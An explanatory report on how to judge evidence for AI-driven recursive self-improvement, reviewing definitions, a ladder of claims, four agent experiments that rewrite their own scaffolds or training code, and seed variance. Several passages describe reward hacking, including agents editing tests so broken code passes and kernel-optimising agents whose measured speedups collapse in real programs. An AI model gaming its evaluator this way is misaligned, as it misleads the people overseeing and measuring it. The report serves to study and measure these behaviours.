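# Judging evidence for AI-driven self-improvement from small-scale agent experiments

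## What counts as AI-driven self-improvement?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s. Since 2025, many research teams have published experiments in which a language model edits the software around it or adjusts the training of a smaller model, then tests the result and keeps the change if it scores better. People often cite these experiments as early signs of recursive self-improvement. How strongly each experiment supports that claim depends on what it measured.

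### Good's argument and what it left open

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of AI-driven self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. According to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

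A machine that can design a better one does not guarantee an explosion, which also requires each round of improvement to enable another at least as large. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. Suppose that one unit of improvement enables the system to find another half unit, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The total approaches two units. If each unit instead leads to 1.1 further units, the rounds keep growing until something outside the process limits them. Yudkowsky also described a pessimistic case in which returns rise only with the logarithm of the effort. A system that invests 1,000 units of cognitive work then gets back about 6.908 units (the natural logarithm of 1,000). Adding those to the original 1,000 raises the return to about 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. Good's premises are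 consistent with all of these cases.

Writers disagree on what the term covers. Two researchers at METR, which assesses the risks of the most capable AI models, reviewed the competing definitions (METR, 2026). Everyone they surveyed had in mind some feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. Some writers apply the term to any such feedback, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to growth without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* falls in the last group. It defines the term as a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

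The definition at the head of this section requires only that the improver get better at improving. Progress need not accelerate, people may be involved, and the improver need not be a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, both point out that the improving system may be a whole research organisation that includes people, AI agents and computers. This definition is practical because an experimenter can check whether one version is a better improver than the last without first deciding how much human help is too much.

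### Help, self-improvement and recursion

A researcher who asks a coding assistant to debug a training run is getting help with AI research, and that help can be substantial. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Such help becomes part of a recursive process only if it leads to a better model that in turn gives better help, and a rising share of AI-written code does not show that this is happening.

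The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes self-improvement from other work by whether the change to the agent persists. An agent that edits a program, reruns a failed test and passes has improved the program, but it starts its next task unchanged. If it adds a tool to its own software or records a reusable skill, its next task runs on a changed system.

Even a lasting change may not improve an agent's ability to make further changes. A better calculator, for example, would help an agent do sums, with no obvious benefit to its skill at redesigning itself. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the defining question is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, draw the same distinction using the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's classification,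 in which "weak" recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and "strong" recursive self-improvement raises the ability to improve. They put virtually all current systems in the weak class, which this report calls plain self-improvement. Wu and colleagues (2026), however, find in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* that systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, though no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

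The essay on persistence holds that true recursion also requires the system to raise the standard it is judged by, without learning to cheat it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, similarly reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that modify their own criteria. This seems too strict as a general requirement. A system could become much better at making improvements while outsiders keep scoring it with the same test, and a fixed test is the easiest way for them to notice the change.

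### The parts of an improvement loop

Most of the experiments use a research agent, which is a language model that uses tools to propose changes, run experiments and act on the results without step-by-step human direction. The code, prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent make up its scaffold, which many papers call a harness. The scaffold does not include the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

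An improvement loop is the cycle of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or rejecting it. To describe one you need to know who proposes the changes, what the proposer may alter, how the evaluator scores the result and what rule decides whether a change stays. The evaluator can be a set of automatic tests, a proof checker, another language model or a human judge. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write the cycle compactly. If Aₜ is the system at round t, P the step that proposes a candidate, F the step that tests it and R the rule for retention, then

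Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ))).

Consider an imaginary agent that solves programming puzzles. It starts with a simple scaffold and solves 40 of 100 practice puzzles.

1. The agent reads the records of its failures and notices that it often submits code it has never run. It proposes a new line in its scaffold: run the code before submitting.
2. The evaluator runs the altered agent on the same 100 puzzles, and it solves 46.
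3. The rule says to keep any change that raises the score, so the change stays.
4. The next cycle begins from the altered agent. Its next proposal scores 44, and the rule discards it.

This loop can be recursive because the current agent proposes the changes (Aₜ is part of P). For example, a habit of running code before submitting it may or may not also help the agent edit its own scaffold. In some of the methods that Zhou and colleagues classify, a separate "teacher" writes the changes, so the agent can keep getting better at its tasks while the teacher stays unchanged.

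Experimenters need to protect the evaluator from the agent. An agent that can edit the tests may change one so that broken code passes, and an agent that cannot edit them may still exploit a bug in them. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

What a success means also depends on what the agent is allowed to change. A scaffold edit is quick to make, easy to undo, and readable by people, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. According to Zhang and colleagues, it remains contested whether gains made at the time of use reflect new strategies or only draw out abilities the model already had. Changing the weights means training the model further. The change then stays with the model in any scaffold, but it is much harder to inspect and can damage other abilities.

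A better training recipe (the code, data and settings that produce the weights) can help every model later trained with it. But it does nothing for the agent that found it until someone uses it to train a successor and sets that successor to work on the next recipe. In many small-scale experiments this never happens, because the agent runs on a large commercial model and the recipe trains a tiny one. In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what precisely the "self" is. The question is useful for these experiments because the model being improved is not the one doing the improving.

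### Some experimental vocabulary

The puzzle agent's score rose from 40 to 46, but several mundane explanations should be ruled out before crediting the new line in the scaffold.

One explanation for a rise from 40 to 46 solved puzzles is luck. Language models choose their words partly at random, and training also involves random choices, such as the order of the data. A *seed* is the number that fixes those choices in a given run. With a different seed, the unchanged agent might solve 37 puzzles, or 44. If it had an independent 40 per cent chance of solving each puzzle, its score would typically differ from 40 by about five, so a single comparison of 40 with 46 is weak evidence that the agent improved.

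A poorly chosen *baseline*, the system that experimenters compare the new one with, also makes every change look better than it is. For example, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up some code that trains a small AI model, and by April 2026 its best model had made the code about 52 times faster. Anthropic warns that this multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

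A *confound* is something that changed along with the component under test and could explain the gain instead. For example, an agent that runs its code before submitting it also uses more computing time on each puzzle, and the extra time might have helped however the agent used it.

In an *ablation*, experimenters remove one component to see how much of the gain depends on it. After ten accepted changes, they might delete the line about running code and keep the other nine. If the deletion also cuts computing time, they can't tell how much of the gain came from the line itself and how much from the extra time, so a careful experimenter lets the agent use that time in some other way.

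Finally, the agent may have adapted to those particular puzzles. A *held-out test* uses tasks or data that the improvement loop had no access to and could not select on, such as 100 new puzzles kept back until the loop has finished.

### The claim ladder

"The agent improved itself" can mean at least five things, and each needs more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | What would support it | What would undermine it |
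|---|---|---|
| The gain is real | Over repeated runs of the whole loop, the new version beats the old one on a held-out test by more than chance variation. | The lead vanishes when experimenters rerun both versions with new seeds or on unseen tasks. |
| The agent caused it | The agent's version beats a baseline that had the same model, computing budget and tuning effort. | Ordinary tuning or random search finds the same gain for the same budget, or a confound accounts for it. |
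| The gain is general | The change also helps on kinds of task, and with models, that played no part in the loop. | The gain appears only on the original benchmark, or comes from reward hacking. |
| The gain transfers to frontier scale | A change found on small models keeps its advantage as experimenters test it on larger ones, up to the most capable. | The advantage shrinks towards nothing as models and training runs grow. |
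| The gains compound | With equal starting material and budgets, each version makes larger improvements than its predecessor did. | Later versions do better at their tasks but no better at producing the next improvement. |

Testing for the last row requires more than a rising score. In the puzzle example, experimenters could give the original scaffold to both the first agent and the improved one, with the same budget, and compare how much each raises its score. If the first agent raises the score from 40 to 46 on average and the improved agent raises it to 52, the loop has produced a better improver. If both reach 46, the loop has only made the agent better at solving puzzles.

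Speed is a poor substitute for this comparison. Burtsev's mathematical model implies that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Ample computing power and many researchers can produce rapid progress with little feedback, while a process that has begun to amplify itself may at first look like ordinary acceleration. In the same model, gains grow from cycle to cycle only when the feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of further progress, so a system could become somewhat better at improving itself and its progress could still slow.

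### Why forecasters care

The METR researchers are interested in AI-driven self-improvement because they want to forecast what AI systems will be able to do, and they need to know whether to expect progress to speed up. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. These forecasts assume that gains compound, and growth models express the strength of the compounding in a single parameter, r.

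Most published experiments test something much closer to the first row of the table. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. Such a study can show that a score rose and, if done carefully enough, that the rise was real. Evidence about compounding would also require comparing how well successive versions make further improvements.

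This leaves forecasters with little evidence either way. The METR researchers list several reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model would speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

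## Which experiments are offered as evidence, and what did they report?

In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025), the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) and AIDE² (2026), agents rewrite agents' scaffolds while the model's weights stay fixed. In a fourth project, by the company Recursive, agents instead work on the code that trains small language models and the code that runs on graphics chips (GPUs).

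### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Some earlier systems divided the work between two agents. In one, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a fixed "meta-agent" repeatedly redesigned a separate agent that did the tasks. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a single agent, SICA, that does both jobs.

SICA could edit its whole Python codebase, including its prompts, its tools and the sub-agents it gave parts of a job to. Most of it ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one sub-agent, used for hard reasoning, ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. The first version could already open and overwrite files, run shell commands and call three sub-agents. It also had an "overseer", a language model that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or had strayed from its task.

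In each iteration, the best version so far reads the results of its predecessors, picks one improvement and writes it into the code. The new version then attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and its results go into an archive. "Best" means the highest utility U, which depends on the score (between 0 and 1), the dollar cost per problem and the time per problem:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s).

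Costs above $10 count as $10, and an agent still running after 300 seconds is stopped and loses half its utility. Cutting an agent's time from 200 seconds to 100 raises its utility by about 0.083, as much as raising its score by 17 percentage points.

The team used four kinds of task. Fifty tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automatic tests check the fix. Another fifty came from LiveCodeBench, which has questions like those in programming competitions. The team built the other two kinds itself, which were editing a file to match a target and finding where a codebase defines a given name.

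The run lasted 15 iterations and cost about $7,000 in fees to the model providers. On the SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 17 per cent to 53 per cent at iteration 14 and ended at 51 per cent. The rise was uneven, with the score reaching 47 per cent at iteration 9 but dropping to 27 per cent at iteration 13. Scores rose less on the other tasks: LiveCodeBench went from 65 to 71 per cent, file editing from 82 to 91 and finding definitions from 35 to 40. The average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70, and the average time fell from 130 seconds to 115.

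Some of these gains can be traced to changes in the agent's code. The first version of SICA could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but the agent soon wrote itself tools that change selected lines. At iteration 9 it added a tool that finds definitions by parsing Python's syntax.

Robeyns and colleagues ran the loop again on questions from the AIME mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found little improvement. The starting agent averaged 76 per cent, while o3-mini without any scaffold scores 87 per cent on AIME and 79 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The main agent had often handed the question to its o3-mini sub-agent. The team suspects that the reasoning aids added by SICA interfered with a model already trained to reason.

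The researchers conclude that an agent can improve itself by editing its own code, particularly for long tasks in which the model gains most from a scaffold. They hoped that better coding would also lead to better self-editing, but they do not report testing this. They add that the five-minute limit probably kept the first version from performing as well as its model could, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing. The agent also struggled to think of ideas that were both new and feasible. A poor early idea tended to lead to variations on the same idea, which could make results vary more between runs.

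### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, called a Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of each changed agent on a coding benchmark.

They also changed the rule about which version to build on. SICA always continues from its best version, so a change that hurts now but would pay off later is a dead end. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every version that still runs and can still edit code, whatever its score, and any of them may become a parent (unless it already has a perfect score). The chance of selection depends on two quantities. If α is the agent's score and n the number of working children it already has, its weight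 is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent's probability of selection is its weight divided by the total for the archive. The first factor in the weight favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has not yet explored much. If one agent solves half of its tasks and another solves a fifth, and neither has any children, their weights are 0.5 and about 0.047, so the search is roughly ten times as likely to pick the better one. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, almost the same as the other's.

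OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent agent failed, along with the benchmark's private tests for that task, and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then produces a child by carrying out the request on its own code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the modified code by hand and found no sign that an agent had memorised answers.

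The parent can change its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the archive or the formula for choosing parents. It starts with only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

The team ran separate experiments on two benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the test tasks for SWE-bench Verified, while o3-mini did them for Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Testing was expensive, so each new agent began with ten tasks. On SWE-bench, agents that showed they could edit code went on to fifty more, and those that solved over 40 per cent and ranked in the archive's top two got a further 140. On Polyglot, agents had to solve over 40 per cent of the first ten tasks to go on to the larger set of fifty.

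Each run lasted 80 iterations and generated one new agent per iteration. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred what the team called "significant API costs". About half of the agents generated on SWE-bench could still edit code.

On SWE-bench the best agent scored 50.0 per cent, compared with 20.0 for the starting agent. On the Polyglot subset the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. The gain was smaller on all of Polyglot, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The team ran the whole loop three times on Polyglot, with a mean result of 40.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. It reports a single run on SWE-bench. Versions of the method with parts removed scored lower.

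Many of the accepted changes resemble SICA's, such as letting the agent view a few lines of a file or replace a single piece of text. Others changed the agent's workflow so that it attempts a task several times and has a second model choose the best attempt. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower on SWE-bench than their own parents, and the team takes this as support for keeping weak versions in the archive.

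The team then tested each finished agent on a benchmark and with models that its search had not used. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2. The agent from the Polyglot run made a modest gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the starting agent's 20.0. Results with other models varied even more. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent and the starting agent 19.0. With the same model, the Polyglot agent scored 36.8 per cent and the starting agent 35.6.

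Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim than the SICA team. They argue that an agent with a higher coding score should also be better at improving itself, because editing an agent is a coding task. They call this a key assumption of their work. They also say that their system still falls short of the best closed-source coding agents, and that nobody knows whether a longer run would bring further gains. Their agents could in principle rewrite the code that trains their own models, but the team left that for future work because of the computing power it would need.

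An agent's high score does not guarantee that its descendants will do well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the Darwin Gödel Machine's successors, guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs.

### AIDE²

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine are coding agents, and they were tested on coding tasks. Weco AI, a company that develops research agents, wanted to improve an agent's skill at AI research itself. It announced AIDE² in July 2026. The full paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed in September and describes two loops, one inside the other.

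In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a way to score it, such as a program that trains a model and is scored on the model's accuracy. The agent drafts new solutions, repairs those that crash and refines the promising ones until it has spent a fixed budget in dollars. The starting version, AIDE₀, is a stripped-down form of an earlier Weco agent and always builds on its highest-scoring solution.

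In the outer loop, an outer agent reads the versions of the inner agent's code so far, along with their grades, and proposes a rewrite of the best one. It may change how the inner agent searches, what goes into its prompts, what it remembers and which solution it submits. The rewritten agent then works through a fixed set of tasks in machine learning engineering, algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and scaffold design. If its grade beats the current best, it becomes the version to edit next.

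Every version gets the same budget on each task, which must cover the model's fees and the cost of running its solutions, so a version can't get a better grade simply by spending more. Each task has a public score, which the inner agent sees as it works, and a private score on data it never sees. The outer loop grades only on the private score, so an inner agent gains nothing by fitting its solution to the public data. But the outer loop uses the private data to decide which versions survive, so those data are not a held-out test of the whole loop.

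The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agents on Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years. It stayed the same throughout the main run, and the agent it revised improved but did not take over the revising.

The main run took eight days and covered the starting agent and 99 proposed rewrites. The loop accepted seven of the rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 that Weco's production agent earned on the same tasks. In two more complete runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites. The paper gives no total cost, though Srikanth and colleagues describe further runs of one follow-up experiment as prohibitively expensive.

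They then tested the starting agent, two evolved versions and the human-built production agent on four outside benchmarks. The evolved versions, AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅, are numbered by the steps that produced them.

| Held-out benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests with long optimisation problems (contest performance) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
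| MLE-Bench: machine learning competitions (average percentile, from 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: research codebases in machine learning (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2: a physics-based weather model (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The evolved agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark. They also clearly beat the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but nearly tied with it on FML-Bench. The weather benchmark, which is the least similar to the tasks in the loop, is a single task that each agent attempted three times. Both evolved agents found much the same solution every time, while the other two agents' results varied widely and came close to that solution at most once.

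Most of those tests used inexpensive or mid-priced models. The team also ran AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5, at $20 per attempt. The evolved scaffold still raised the score on ALE-Bench, but on MLE-Bench the difference was within one standard error. Gemini 3 Flash in the evolved scaffold scored 1858 on ALE-Bench, compared with 1796 for Fable 5 in the original scaffold.

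Reward hacking also fell, although the loop never selected for that. The team asked agents to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a GPU, and showed them only how fast their kernels ran in isolation. It then tested the kernels inside real training programs, in 38 combinations of kernel and program. The team counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel showed a speedup of more than 1.02 times in isolation but crashed, or lost over half of that speedup, in the real program. The rate fell from 55 per cent (21 cases) for AIDE₀ to 39 per cent for AIDE₄₇ and 32 per cent (12 cases) for AIDE₈₅. The human-built agent's rate was 39 per cent.

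These figures differ from those Weco first announced. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's account of the July announcement, lists three held-out benchmarks, none of them FML-Bench, and reports that reward hacking fell from 63 to 34 per cent.

AIDE₈₅ differs from its ancestor, AIDE₀, mainly in how it searches and what it puts in its prompts. AIDE₀ tends to refine descendants of a single draft. AIDE₈₅ maintains five styles of solution, from conservative to aggressive, and gives more attempts to the styles that have worked best. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution so far and continues it in a different style. AIDE₀ pastes the full history of its work into many of its prompts, while AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary. By the end of a run, AIDE₈₅'s prompts were about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which left more money for further attempts.

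Other changes are harder to assess. One rule penalises solutions with suspiciously high scores, but it never changed a choice when the team replayed it on the held-out runs. Another change fixed a scoring script that marked a solution as failing every test case if one case crashed. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the evolved agent account for its performance.

Their main claim is that recursive self-improvement led the agent to do more research for the same money, and that the gains carry over to new tasks. They use "recursive self-improvement" to mean a loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. This is weaker than the definition used here, which also requires the improved agent to be better at making the next improvement.

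The team tested the stronger condition separately in what it called the "ignition test". It ran AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop for 50 steps and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role, three times each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level sooner, but the team judged the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. In its July announcement, quoted by Noqta, Weco wrote, "we believe we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system."

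### Recursive's automated research system

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 11, 2026) presents the fourth system, which works on the materials of AI research. The system proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. It pursues many lines of research at once, merges those that look promising, and checks apparent gains for reward hacking and chance variation. The company chose benchmarks with quick experiments, clear scores and relatively little noise.

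| Benchmark | Measure | Earlier best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat autoresearch | Error of a small language model after five minutes of training, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | 79.7 s | 77.5 s |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score on 235 GPU kernels, where 1.0 is an estimate of the best possible | 0.699 | 0.754 |

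The first two gains are each just under 3 per cent of the earlier best. On the kernels, the system closed about 18 per cent of the gap to the estimated limit.

The NanoChat benchmark comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" project, in which an agent works overnight on a small training program. Recursive compared its result with that of autoresearch@home, a later public effort in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked on the same problem. Before the comparison, Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from the public solution and averaged that solution's score over ten seeds. Recursive also reports that its program matches the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result about 1.3 times faster, in training time, than the public solution does.

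The starting program was already well tuned, so the company repeated the search from a plain, unoptimised model. The error fell from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the public best. Recursive warns that the system may not have rediscovered the techniques by itself, since its underlying language models may already have learned many of them. The company credits its best solutions to a combination of many changes, including a richer short-term memory in the model and different optimiser settings.

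Recursive describes these results as early and says its design builds on previous work towards recursively self-improving AI. But in these experiments the system improved training programs and kernels, and the benchmark scores measure those products. In a conference talk also titled *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) distinguishes truly self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs like the NanoChat ones.

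### What each design could test

The table below shows which claims on the ladder each of the four projects tested. "Yes" means that the experiment included a suitable test of the claim, whatever the outcome, and "partly" means that the test covered only some of what the claim requires. AIDE² therefore gets a "yes" for compounding, although its ignition test was inconclusive. The Darwin Gödel Machine gets a "partly" for compounding because one of its comparison runs kept the original agent as the editor throughout, which let the team test whether using improved agents as editors raised scores.

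| Experiment | The gain is real | The agent caused it | The gain is general | It transfers to frontier scale | The gains compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | No: one coding run, scored on the tasks that guided it | No: no rival method with the same budget | No: no tests of the finished agent on new kinds of task | No | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Partly: three runs on Polyglot, one on SWE-bench | Partly: runs with parts of the method removed | Yes: another benchmark, other languages and other models | Partly: a newer model, on the same kinds of task | Partly: a run with a fixed editor |
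| AIDE² | Partly: three runs, with held-out tests of agents from one | Partly: equal budgets and a human-built rival | Yes: four held-out benchmarks and other models | Partly: Claude Fable 5, on two small benchmarks | Yes: the ignition test |
| Recursive's system | Partly: checks for chance variation and reward hacking | Partly: comparison with the best public results | No: separate solutions for each benchmark | No: small models and single kernels | No: the system did not rewrite itself |

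## How large is run-to-run variation beside the reported gains?

Judging the first claim on the ladder, that a gain is real, requires knowing the run-to-run variation, which is how much scores differ when someone repeats the same procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise on SWE-bench is far larger than the variation measured on that benchmark. Gains of one to three points, which are much more common in work on coding agents, are often no larger than the variation.

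### Lessons from earlier work on seeds

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good outcomes, ran into this problem years before the first self-improving coding agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages with a standard test, which gave p = 0.0016. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.05 as a sign of a real difference, but these groups differed only in their seeds. Papers of that period often averaged fewer than five runs.

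Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari video games. Earlier papers had mostly relied on three or five runs. To see what such papers might have reported, the team drew small samples from its 100 runs. The results varied widely, and one algorithm with a lower published score than a rival may be the better of the two. Comparing median scores reliably on this benchmark took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that folk wisdom suggested.

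Bouthillier and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that chance variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next. They also ran several automated methods of searching for good training settings, such as the learning rate, 20 times each. On average, the results varied about as much across these runs as when they changed a network's random starting weights. Such a search is a simple improvement loop, and one run of it shows only one of a range of possible results.

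The same problem also appears in language models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. The variation was largest on small tests such as the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, where one more correct answer out of 30 adds 3.3 points. Several small models had reported gains from extra reinforcement learning on a shared starting model. On retesting, those gains fell within the range of scores the starting model produced when only the seed changed, while models trained on worked examples held up better.

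### Three sources of variation

Someone who doubts a score from an improvement loop can grade the same output again, run the same agent again, or repeat the whole loop from its starting point.

Grading appears to add very little variation, at least for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) took 1,929 evaluations from its published archive, each of a patch (a change to existing code) that some version of the agent had written for a SWE-bench task. They ran the tests on every patch six times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. With four processors, the verdict changed between runs in only two of the 1,929 cases.

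In another 23 cases, the new verdicts matched one another but not the archived ones. Some of these had ordinary causes, such as a revised list of required tests or a test that needed a web page the replay could not reach. None of the disagreements changed which version of the agent scored best, or how the full system ranked against two versions with parts removed. The team knew before starting that the margins were wide. The best version had solved 100 of its 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to flip to erase that lead.

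In their replay, Ding and colleagues graded patches that the agents had already written and kept the search history as recorded. No agent wrote a new patch, and no changed score led the search to a different parent. The replay therefore supports the 50 per cent score for those patches, but it does not show whether a second run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would also reach 50 per cent.

Rerunning the same agent produces much more variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off random word choice in the model did not help, because small numerical differences in the computation remained. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few per cent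 of the text and followed different strategies.

One agent in that study solved 52.9 per cent of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5 per cent in all five, so its results varied between attempts on more than a third of the tasks. In Ding and colleagues' replay, about one stored patch in a thousand got different results in different grading runs.

Scores vary more from run to run when a test has fewer tasks. Many of the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 tasks were around 1.5 points. If tasks vary independently, the same agents' scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points on 50 tasks, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. SICA's rise from 17 to 53 per cent on 50 SWE-bench tasks is more than five times that last figure. Its rise from 65 to 71 per cent on LiveCodeBench is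 three tasks out of 50 and could easily be luck. The comparison is rough because SICA used a different model, but a somewhat different standard deviation would not change either conclusion.

In loops that train a model, the training itself adds another source of chance. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a project on low-cost training of coding agents, scored 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each. The standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2, while papers in this field typically report improvements of one to three points. One experiment compared training examples that were slightly too long for the model and had to be cut. With two of the seeds, examples of which 95 per cent fitted gave better results than examples of which 92 per cent fitted. With the third seed, the 95 per cent version scored 2.2 points lower, so a team that ran only that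 seed would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) found similar spreads when AI agents tried to improve a small language model. Most standard deviations across three training seeds were between one and three points. On coding tests, the starting model scored 65.0. The final models that Anthropic's Claude Code produced averaged 70.5, with a standard deviation of 1.7, which looks like a real gain. Those from OpenAI's Codex averaged 63.9, with a standard deviation of 6.9, so a single seed could have shown a clear gain or a clear loss.

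### Why repeating the whole loop can matter most

A whole-loop run is one complete execution of an improvement loop from its starting point. Repeated runs vary for all the reasons described so far, and also because early luck changes what the loop does next.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment on Polyglot shows how this can happen. An agent that failed the ten-task screening got no further testing, so one lucky task could lift its final score from 0.3 to 0.4. Under the formula for choosing parents, that raises the agent's weight from 0.12 to 0.27, making it more than twice as likely to be the parent of the next version. In a repeat of the experiment, a different agent would get lucky. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that automated searches for scaffolds selected inferior ones because the scores they relied on varied so much.

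Different paths can still end at similar scores. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) replayed the steps at which searches over programs had made breakthroughs. The same prompt almost never produced the same program again, but the new program typically recovered a substantial part of the score. The final scores of the Darwin Gödel Machine's three whole-loop runs on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. The spread has to be measured for each kind of loop, which few teams have done.

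In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured run-to-run variation in two agents that improve by taking notes. Both agents work through a long series of web-browsing tasks, writing down lessons after each one and consulting them later. Agent Workflow Memory saves routines from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from successes and failures. The team ran each agent through the whole series three times, and did the same with an otherwise identical agent that kept no notes.

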